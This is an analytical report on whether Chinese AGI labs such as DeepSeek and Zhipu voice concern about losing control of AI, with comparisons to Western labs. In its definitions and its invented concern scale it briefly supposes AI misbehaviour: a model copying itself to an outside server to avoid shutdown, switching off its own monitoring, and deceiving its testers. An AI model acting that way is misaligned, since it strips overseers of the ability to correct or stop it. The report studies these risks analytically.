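# Whether China's AGI-seeking AI labs voice concern about loss of control

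## The labs and what would count as voicing concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, say they are building it. Alibaba also aims to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. American developers with the same ambition, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, have long warned publicly that such systems could slip out of human control. It is less clear whether the Chinese companies share that worry.

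The question is whether Chinese companies that say they are building AGI or superintelligence also say, sign, publish or do anything that shows concern that such systems could escape human control. Concern about forbidden content, leaked data, lost jobs or hackers does not count. The views of the Chinese government and Chinese academics count only where they shape what a company says.

### The companies

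Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the parameters that determine a model's output. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models this way. By late November 2026 some of the leading companies had begun to withhold weights.

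DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou. ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* estimates that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds about 67 per cent of it after a funding round that valued the company at more than 600 billion yuan (over 80 billion dollars). The new shareholders include the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom and the internet company Tencent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). DeepSeek's release list dates the flagship V4-Pro to 13 August 2026 and the low-cost V4.1-Flash to 10 September, with an update in October. DeepSeek made its name by releasing open weights, and it published its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything with it.

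Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is publicly traded. In the summer of 2026 its market value at times exceeded a trillion Hong Kong dollars (about 128 billion US dollars), on revenue of 106 million US dollars the year before (Fortune, 2026). Subscribers can use its main model, GLM-5.4, but Z.ai plans to release the weights only after it finishes its safety work. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* notes that the company has set no date.

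Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup led by chief executive Yang Zhilin, and Alibaba is one of its large investors. In early November it released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). MiniMax and StepFun are startups of the same generation, and Meinhardt and colleagues list both among the "tigers" of Chinese AI that pursue open models. MiniMax released a text model called M2.5 in early 2026, and StepFun's models are called Step.

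Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, is a much larger business, and its Qwen team has made some of the most widely downloaded open models in the world. But the company is not releasing the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Four more organisations serve as comparison cases. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao on its Seed models. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched Hy4 in November 2026 after publishing the weights of a preview version in August, and has promised to release the full model's weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had previously argued for closed models. Shanghai AI Lab, which develops the Intern models, is a state-backed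 research institute, so it is useful for seeing what Chinese researchers publish under less commercial pressure.

### The dispute over AGI ambitions

Some observers doubt that these labs are pursuing AGI. *An anon asks the question*, published in early 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer cited founders' statements, such as Liang's "Our destination is AGI." The skeptic pointed out that Baidu's chief executive thought AGI was far off, that investors wanted quick returns, and that chips were scattered across small clusters, whereas a firm pursuing AGI would have pooled them. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, mainly because of what the government was doing. It added that founders such as Liang and Yang dream of AGI while policymakers prefer practical gains.

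Later writers have split along similar lines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics and say little about AGI, with Liang and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as the exceptions. An essay in The Wire China, a business magazine, found that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was near. Another article in the magazine, written after strong releases from Moonshot and Zhipu in the summer of 2026, called it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is "not AGI-pilled" (industry slang for believing that AGI is likely within years).

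Much of this disagreement comes from treating the state and the companies as one actor. We can learn little about what Liang wants from evidence that ministries want AI in factories and hospitals. The skeptic's argument about money is also out of date. In early 2025 ChinaTalk wrote that no major Chinese startup was worth more than $3.3 billion, with DeepSeek's value unknown. DeepSeek and Zhipu have since passed that mark many times over. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that in June 2026 DeepSeek was hoping to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on the same goal.

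The doubt about vocabulary is harder to dismiss, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks without necessarily matching a person at any of them. The term is also used in marketing. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke about the bubble, and advises asking what a speaker means by AGI, and who is meant by "China", before deciding how serious anyone is. Wu, for one, has defined AGI as AI able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, which is plainly more than a versatile chatbot. It is fair to ask a company that announces such a goal about its dangers, whether or not its engineers believe in the date.

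### Dangers that are easy to confuse

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems act against people's wishes in a way that people can no longer correct or stop. For example, operators are losing control of a model if, during a routine job, it copies itself to an outside server so that they cannot shut it off. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. Either could end in catastrophe, but the remedies differ. A developer can fight misuse by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training, but these steps do little about a system that pursues aims of its own.

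Content safety means keeping a model from producing illegal, offensive or politically forbidden output, and it has been the main focus of Chinese AI rules so far. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The term covers both training a chatbot to follow instructions politely and researching whether a very capable system would deceive the people who test it. A lab can therefore run an alignment team without considering loss of control.

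### The word *anquan*

In Chinese the difficulty begins a step earlier, because the word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety", in the sense of freedom from accidental harm, and "security", in the sense of protection against attackers. Translators have to pick one, and the choice can be arbitrary. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* is CSET's translation of a draft Chinese standard for AI services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the word as "safety" in most places, although the Chinese drafters' own English title used "security".

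The finished standard gives a good idea of what *anquan* means to a Chinese compliance department. It lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top (*How China Sees AI Safety*, China Media Project, 2025). Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. To test the effect, China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, asked three chatbots in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave stock praise of government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some and added remarks on national unity.

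So when an executive says "we take *anquan* seriously", he may be talking about censorship, protecting customers' data, or preventing machines from escaping control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge with *anquan* in its title, and readers abroad disagreed about which meaning it had. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on the need to guard against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also helped to write the standard, and concluded that the pledge probably puts political security first. The overlap shows that these firms knew the political meaning well, but they may have meant other things too, and only the pledge's individual clauses can settle that.

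In practice, it is best to ignore the word and look for the harm the speaker names. If a speaker from a Chinese company names none, the cautious reading is that he is talking about content and data, because the law already requires the company to work on those.

### A scale of concern

The scale below has fixed steps for comparing what companies say and do. It was made for this reference, and no lab or regulator uses it. All five examples are invented.

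| Step | What the statement or act contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of risk | "We will reach AGI within five years and put it in every home." |
| 1 | Content, privacy, jobs or misuse only | "Our model must not leak personal data or help anyone write a virus." |
| 2 | Loss of control as a possibility | "An AI cleverer than people might one day stop obeying them. Scientists should study this." |
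| 3 | Loss of control as a matter for the company's own plans | "Our next model will do much of our research, and we do not yet know how to check its work. We have to solve that first." |
| 4 | A cost accepted because of loss of control | "In tests our new model switched off its own monitoring. We have stopped training it until we understand why, and we will miss our launch date." |

In step 1, the speaker warns of danger from a person or a forbidden text. In step 2, the danger comes from the system itself. In step 3, the speaker talks about his own company's next model rather than humanity in general. Fewer speakers go this far, since anyone can agree that humanity should be careful. In step 4, the company gives something up because it is concerned about losing control, for example by launching late, cancelling a training run, or taking computing power away from its products.

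Each step applies to a single statement or act, so the same company can be at step 3 in an interview and at step 1 in its user policy. A bare "we take *anquan* seriously" is step 1. A low step doesn't mean that a company is careless, since it can give up some of a model's capability for safety and still be at step 1. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit malicious use, and says that the model solves 81 per cent of the problems on a hard hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. This is step 1 because Moonshot was concerned with what people might do with the model rather than with loss of control.

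### What each kind of evidence can show

Speeches are weak evidence of what a founder believes. A founder who talks about AGI is often addressing recruits and investors, and one who talks about its dangers may have officials or foreign journalists in mind. In a comment thread at ChinaTalk, a reader claimed that at many Chinese companies that advertise AGI, few employees have any idea what it means. The ChinaTalk writer conceded that most employees may not connect their work with AGI, but wondered whether American firms were so different outside a few frontier labs. Anyone who dismisses a founder's warning as public relations should treat his AGI promise the same way. A speech about losing control does at least show that the speaker knows the idea and is willing to voice it publicly.

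Signing a safety pledge also demands little of a company. The pledges that Chinese and Western companies have signed are voluntary, and a firm that signs alongside its rivals gives up no advantage to them. The pledges are useful because outsiders can later check what a company did against the text it signed.

Company documents vary in how well they show concern. A prospectus lists risks because investors may sue over omissions, so a paragraph on runaway AI there may reflect a lawyer's caution more than a founder's fear. A research paper on alignment shows that someone at the lab had time and computing power for the subject, but not that managers would hold back a product because of the findings. Outside graders rely largely on such published material, so a company that publishes more can outscore one that is more careful.

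Delays and withheld releases are stronger evidence, because labs lose money or reputation by them, but the reason for them is seldom clear. Z.ai promised to release the weights of the model before GLM-5.4 within two weeks and largely did so. It has made the release of GLM-5.4's weights depend on safety work and given no date, while subscribers pay to use the model. Xataka reads safety as the official argument for a paywall. Both motives may be at work, and outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai would have waited if waiting had brought in no subscriptions. Keeping weights closed is even weaker evidence. OhmyNews explains Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed as a way to tie customers to a subscription, and mentions no safety motive.

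A lab's silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. Chinese companies must file their models with the internet regulator before a public launch, and China Media Project argues that the Party's aims for AI put serious constraints on firms and scientists. A founder who worries about losing control of AI may have good reason to use only approved vocabulary, or may have voiced that worry only in Chinese, to a small audience. Silence is still meaningful evidence when a company often talks about AGI and publishes long technical reports, but it is very weak evidence when the company rarely says anything publicly.

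## Why the labs were founded, in China and in the West

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. TIME describes their mission as developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems. That description doesn't mention risk, but in 2011 Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about 500 million dollars, it agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the company always had an AGI safety group but that he struggled to staff it. The first recruit, around 2013, agreed to work only part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career.

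OpenAI's founders went further and treated the danger as a reason to start the organisation. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, reprints the email as evidence of what the founders intended.

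In its gentler public announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could "damage society if built or used incorrectly". "Built incorrectly" would cover a machine that escapes control, but also one that merely breaks down, so the announcement reaches step 2 on the concern scale only if read generously. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) reported the launch alongside Musk's blunter opinion that AI was arguably the "biggest existential threat to mankind".

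OpenAI's 2018 Charter responded to the worry with a promise about OpenAI's own conduct. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and expressed fear that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter justified building AGI by arguing that an organisation that only campaigned for safety would have too little influence, so OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge. This is about step 3, since OpenAI was making plans for its own work, though it did not say what an unsafe AGI would do.

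Former OpenAI employees led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic (2021) introduced the company as "an AI safety and research company" that would make large models more steerable, interpretable and robust. The announcement mentioned no catastrophe, and a strict reader would put the same words from a Chinese company at step 1 at most. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller explanation. It says the founders believed AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution but "aren't confident it will go well", and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to be reliably honest and harmless. It compares people supervising a system more competent than themselves to a chess novice, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system pursues goals that conflict with theirs, it warns, "the consequences could be dire".

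Anthropic gives several reasons for building such systems despite that fear. Some of the dangers may appear only in models close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models do turn out to be dangerous, someone has to have one to prove it. It admits that this kind of safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research first, waiting to offer it to the public until Claude was less far ahead of what others had released. That is close to step 4, because the company passed up an early launch, although it seems to have been worried about speeding up the field rather than about losing control of Claude.

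### Zhipu, DeepSeek and the startups of 2021 to 2023

Zhipu (Z.ai) grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* dates the company to 2019 and its line of GLM models to March 2021, when a data-mining and knowledge-engineering group at Tsinghua released the first one. In a short profile in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the company traces itself to "technology transfer" from Tsinghua, meaning the conversion of academic research into a business. It says it combines "its AGI mission with the aspiration for domestically-developed large-scale models", and it lists China's first ten-billion-parameter model and first conversational model among its achievements.

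Z.ai's profile is more informative than most company profiles because it appears in a document about the risks of AI. Z.ai wrote the document with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose own profile, just above Z.ai's, mentions preparing the world for catastrophic risks. Z.ai had good reason to say that it had worried about AGI from the start, but it wrote about technical firsts and national self-reliance instead.

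DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund with which Liang Wenfeng had made his money by using AI to trade Chinese shares. Fortune (2025) recounts that in April 2023 High-Flyer announced it would move beyond investment and "explore the essence of AGI", and that it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group a month later. In the announcement, High-Flyer quoted advice it attributed to the film director François Truffaut, to be insanely ambitious and insanely sincere. In an interview that May, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a reporter asked Liang why a quantitative fund would want to build large models. He answered that the models had no direct connection to finance, which was why he had created a separate company, and explained the project in terms of his curiosity about human-level AI and the mysteries of AGI. ChinaTalk observed in its notes to a later interview that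 DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety or the stakes for humanity.

Like OpenAI, DeepSeek began by refusing to depend on investors. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and High-Flyer paid for everything at DeepSeek, which in 2024 had no plans to raise money. OpenAI said it wanted this freedom so it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, whereas Liang wanted room for research with no early payoff. Both labs later took outside money, OpenAI from 2019 and DeepSeek in 2026.

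The founders of the other startups came from industry and academic machine learning. Yan Junjie was a vice president at SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition, before he started MiniMax, whose slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone". Jiang Daxin left a senior post at Microsoft to start StepFun in 2023. Yang Zhilin, a researcher who trained at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, started Moonshot the same year. Moonshot says it seeks the best way to turn energy into intelligence. These are engineering and product goals, so they would be at step 0, like the founding statements of Zhipu and DeepSeek, whatever the founders later said about risk.

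Alibaba took up superintelligence long after its founding, so it has a corporate strategy on AGI but no founding story about it.

### Western labs that do not fit

Western labs are not uniformly more cautious than Chinese ones, as Meta and Mistral show. Meta built its AI lab inside an advertising business, much as Alibaba built its own inside a cloud business. The lab's first head was Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could destroy humanity. When Mark Zuckerberg set out his plans for superintelligence in 2025, he mentioned new safety concerns only in a sentence or two. Mistral, a French company, resembles the Chinese startups even more closely. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in the spring of 2023, at about the same time as Moonshot and StepFun, to make efficient models and release many of them openly. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has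 dismissed talk of AGI as something close to religion.

The third company, Elon Musk's xAI, did give a safety reason for its founding. Musk announced it in July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe", which sounds like Liang's curiosity, but he presented curiosity as a safety measure. He argued that a system that cared above all about understanding the universe would want to keep humanity around, since a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. This argument reaches step 3 because it assumes that xAI's own product will decide for itself whether to spare us, which makes it a claim about loss of control. Few alignment researchers would accept an interest in people as a guarantee of their safety, since a system could hold people captive because it finds them interesting.

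Musk's case is also a reason not to infer too much from founding claims. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. In a 2026 explanation of why Chinese labs keep up so well, Interconnects argued that they release models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and spend much of that time on testing. It placed Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, closer to the Chinese labs.

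The contrast is between three or four Western labs and nearly everyone else, since most developers anywhere began with a technical or commercial ambition. Still, no Chinese lab has a founding record like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, probably in part because of who was available to fund and staff such a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years paying for research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million. Tsinghua backed Zhipu, and a hedge fund backed DeepSeek. Timing also matters, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all began within about half a year of ChatGPT's release, when the pressing problem for Chinese engineers was how to catch up.

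### Whether founding motives matter

Founders' motives matter partly because founders choose the staff. Legg told TIME that he used to raise the arrival of AGI and its risks with job applicants to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. A lab that recruits this way ends up with people who have at least thought about the problem. Recruits to a Chinese lab may have a different picture of AGI, though the evidence here is a single employee. Liu (2026), in a profile for the magazine Renwu, describes a young woman, apparently on Moonshot's staff, for whom AGI means creating "N Einsteins" and putting them to work for humanity.

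Founding documents also give people commitments to enforce. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter's clause on helping a rival and the cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. When OpenAI later proposed to end its nonprofit board's control, former employees were among those who signed *Not for Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They could quote the articles of incorporation, the Charter and Altman's testimony to Congress. The next month, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. A DeepSeek engineer who feared the company was building something it could not control would have no such documents to quote.

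OpenAI gave up the cap on returns in the same reorganisation. It had also promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control systems cleverer than people. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* reports, citing an investigation by The New Yorker, that the team received far less before OpenAI dissolved it. When the magazine's reporters asked to speak with someone at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, a spokesperson told them he was not familiar with the term.

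OpenAI's statements of its aims have also changed. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) copied from OpenAI's website the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible", without "safely". The Charter is still posted, but Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which sets out the ideas that now guide the company, leaves out the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman kept a looser expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious alignment problems "before proceeding further".

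Founders also benefit from the stories they tell about why they started their labs. Saying "We are building it because it is dangerous" implies that the product will be powerful, and stated reasons can grow tidier with time. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a Financial Times article from May 2021 in which two people familiar with the split from OpenAI traced it to differences over the group's direction after Microsoft invested a billion dollars. That account is compatible with a quarrel about safety, but it is less flattering. Liang's account deserves the same suspicion. Fortune notes that High-Flyer had suffered losses after regulators tightened the rules on quantitative trading, and that its turn to AI matched the government's priorities, so curiosity was surely not the only reason.

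A more serious charge is that the safety motive helped cause the race. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, which owned DeepMind, and the Amodeis then left OpenAI to build a safer company. Each step added a well-funded competitor. OpenAI had vowed to avoid a reckless race, but its release of ChatGPT set off the rush in which Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek began. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may be sincere about safety and still face commercial pressure to cut corners, as any private company would. When Patel put the charge to Legg, Legg conceded that DeepMind had "accelerated capabilities", but added that good ideas tend to occur to several groups at once, so much of the progress would have happened before long anyway.

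Who is right in this dispute depends on that last claim. If AGI was coming at roughly the same speed regardless, a careful lab at the front does little harm and may help. But if AGI became unstoppable partly because the founders were convinced nobody could stop it, Anthropic's reasoning is self-defeating. The answer also affects how we should judge the Chinese labs. A founder who says nothing about danger but trails the leaders by some months may have done less to bring the danger closer than one who warned of it and went first.

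Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens such a motive. In 2023 the company planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and later that year it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy with a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks. The change is easy to defend, because a lab that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one, but it makes a pause depend on how far behind competitors are, apparently including the Chinese labs. Interconnects found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests, although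 it thought Anthropic very likely had much better unreleased models.

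## What DeepSeek and Zhipu say about AGI and its dangers

Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu gave safety as a reason for its founding, but either could have become concerned as its models improved. DeepSeek's record is easier to judge. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely appears in public, but he has talked about AGI at length three times. In December 2026, the company published a policy on the most serious risks of its models.

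### Two interviews about curiosity and price

Liang gave his best-known interviews to 暗涌Waves, a business publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. Its readers mostly invest in startups or run them. In the first, he attributed DeepSeek to his curiosity about human-level AI. The second was largely about price. DeepSeek had priced its V2 model so low that Zhipu cut one of its own prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang told 暗涌 that he had not meant to start a price war. His rule was not to sell at a loss or make a huge profit, and he thought everyone should be able to afford AI.

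The interviewer asked Liang why DeepSeek had designed a new model architecture when most Chinese companies copied the one behind Meta's Llama. Liang said that copying was reasonable for a company that wanted to build applications, but that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI and so needed architectures that got more ability out of limited resources. He treated AGI as a reason to do basic research. Neither interview covers danger, and both are at step 0 on the concern scale. Liang's moral theme is that AI should be cheap and widely shared, and his colleagues have since taken it up.

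### Four hours with investors

Liang said far more on 20 May 2026, in a closed online meeting with investors who were about to put money into DeepSeek. The host asked them not to record it or pass on sensitive details. A transcript was circulating by July, and 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed it with warnings that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that the editors had not heard the recording. It also warned that software had transcribed the speech, AI had tidied the text, and the file did not identify the speakers. Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* assigns the lines to Liang, the host and the investors, so someone must have added those labels afterwards.

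There is still some reason to trust the gist of the transcript. Five weeks before 虎嗅网 printed it, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. The South China Morning Post published Jiang's report and later an article by Feng (2026), *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, that treated the transcript as a guide to Liang's thinking.

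In the transcript, Liang describes the path to AGI as a staircase. DeepSeek has already climbed one step, chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Next comes continual learning. Liang says today's models can outdo people when given complete instructions, but cannot learn a job over two months as a new employee does. Once they can, he says, they will be able to do everything people do, including developing their own next version. Robots come last, and Liang expects the models to do most of the work of designing them by then.

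Liang calls the stage at which a model improves itself a "singularity", though he thinks the word is misleading because the change will be gradual. When an investor asked whether that meant there was no tipping point, he agreed, but added that progress would not be linear because AI can speed up AI research. In answer to another question that touched on what AGI should do, he said it should help DeepSeek build the next model. He said the company already works this way, with each new model meant to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers and then to customers.

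This is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a stronger one, and it frightens many people at Western labs. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi also warned, in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026), that once models help develop their successors, their abilities may grow too quickly for people to restrain them. Liang presents the same process to his investors as the least tiring route to the goal, since DeepSeek would not even have to work overtime.

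The "biggest risk" he names is that staff will leave. He says that if the team stays together, DeepSeek is certain to achieve AGI, and any other setback will delay it by a year at most. He treats hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, as a product problem that better training can reduce and that is not a priority. He doesn't mention alignment or keeping control of a model that builds its successor. His investors asked about chips, data, timing and the stock market, but not about either of these.

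In his talk about AGI, Liang repeatedly uses the word "restraint" (克制), by which he means commercial restraint rather than caution about the technology. He argues that a company hoping to take five per cent of the world's economic output will lose to a rival content with one per cent, so DeepSeek should take a modest profit, publish its models and leave most applications to others. His argument concerns how to divide the gains from AGI, on the assumption that AGI will do what its makers want.

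Garbled transcription is unlikely to explain why the leaked document omits risk, since it can spoil a name or a number but would hardly remove a whole topic from four hours of talk. An editor could have cut it. The audience matters more, because investors who hear the word "risk" think first of their money. But Anthropic warned investors of existential dangers in its own share prospectus, as The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* points out, though lawyers help write prospectuses. The fairest reading is that in May 2026 Liang expected machines to improve themselves and did not think this alarming enough to mention, at least to the people financing it. That is step 0, as is DeepSeek's drive to recruit staff for AGI, which Semafor reported in June.

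### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

The most pessimistic public statement by anyone at DeepSeek came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher, on 7 November 2025. He was speaking at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), this was the first time that Hangzhou's best-known young technology companies, the "six little dragons", had shared a stage. The other five, which make robots, video games, design software and brain-computer interfaces, sent their chief executives.

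Asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress, Chen said AI could be a great help in the short term but might threaten jobs within five to ten years. Within ten to twenty years, he said, it could "take over the rest of work", society could face a "massive challenge", and technology companies would have to act as a "defender". Journalists have sometimes made the speech sound like a prophecy of doom. One website ran Reuters' account under the headline *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), while RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gave the same text an accurate headline, *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025).

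The English phrase "take over" is somewhat misleading. Reuters added in brackets that Chen meant the work humans perform, and nothing in the quotations suggests that machines would seize power or refuse to stop. In DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, he wants companies to disclose which professions are likely to disappear, which fits this reading. Disclosure would help workers choose new careers, but it would do nothing about a system that resisted its operators.

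Chen's warning is therefore at step 1. He evidently expects AI that matches people at nearly all work, and he said that he viewed its effect on society negatively, but he did not raise loss of control. His words carry more weight than an employee's usually would because DeepSeek sent him to represent it at its first public appearance in almost a year. Liang had last appeared in February, at a televised meeting between President Xi Jinping and business leaders.

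### An engineer who fears Anthropic

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who reportedly worked on the V4.1 models, voiced alarm about AGI on his personal account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. He wrote that he did not especially want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or an eventual AGI. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply such systems openly and cheaply, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026). He feared that if a few companies hoarded the best models, ordinary people would find it increasingly hard to rise and the future would resemble the video game Cyberpunk 2077. He compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had stayed at DeepSeek partly because it published its models openly.

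Liu wrote during an American debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb* covered Liu's post alongside these warnings. Liu and Coxon agree that AGI would be immensely powerful, but Liu fears the owners of the systems rather than the systems themselves.

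Liu's comparison shows the difference, because a bomb has no aims of its own. It is terrible in Hitler's hands because it does what Hitler wants. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman showed a similar suspicion of a rival when he hoped that someone other than Google would get to AGI first, but OpenAI's founders also feared that AI itself might go wrong. Liu expressed no such fear. One engineer's private post can't establish where his employer falls on the scale, though it would count as step 1 if it could. It does show how far Liang's theme of cheap, shared AI has spread. Publishing weights is the obvious remedy if the great danger is concentration, but it may make things worse if the danger is loss of control, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

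### The policy that appeared and vanished

DeepSeek addressed loss of control on 3 December 2026, when it posted a 12-page summary of a "systemic risk" policy on its website. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek wrote that, according to a growing body of research, the most advanced general models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. DeepSeek named four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* in the business newspaper Yicai, explains that DeepSeek described loss of control as people losing the ability to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down. 刘 began by remarking that DeepSeek, too, had begun to pay attention to AI escaping control.

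Like alignment researchers, the company distinguished between models that can deceive people but aren't inclined to and models that can and are inclined to. An ordinary skill test measures only ability, so a developer that relied on such tests alone could pass a dangerous model.

The policy also requires DeepSeek to test a model without the filters that protect its online service before publishing the model's weights, because those filters are not included with the weights. If the model matches the world's best in one of the four areas, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after an analysis shows an ample margin of safety and the company has recorded that finding. A committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal and policy, oversees the process. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

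This policy places DeepSeek at step 3 because in it the company named loss of control as a danger of its own models and tied a decision about them to that danger. Liang had told investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open too, because he did not think closing them would necessarily bring any benefit. Seven months later, the company still defended open weights and did not regard openness itself as a risk, but it had written down a reason to keep a model closed.

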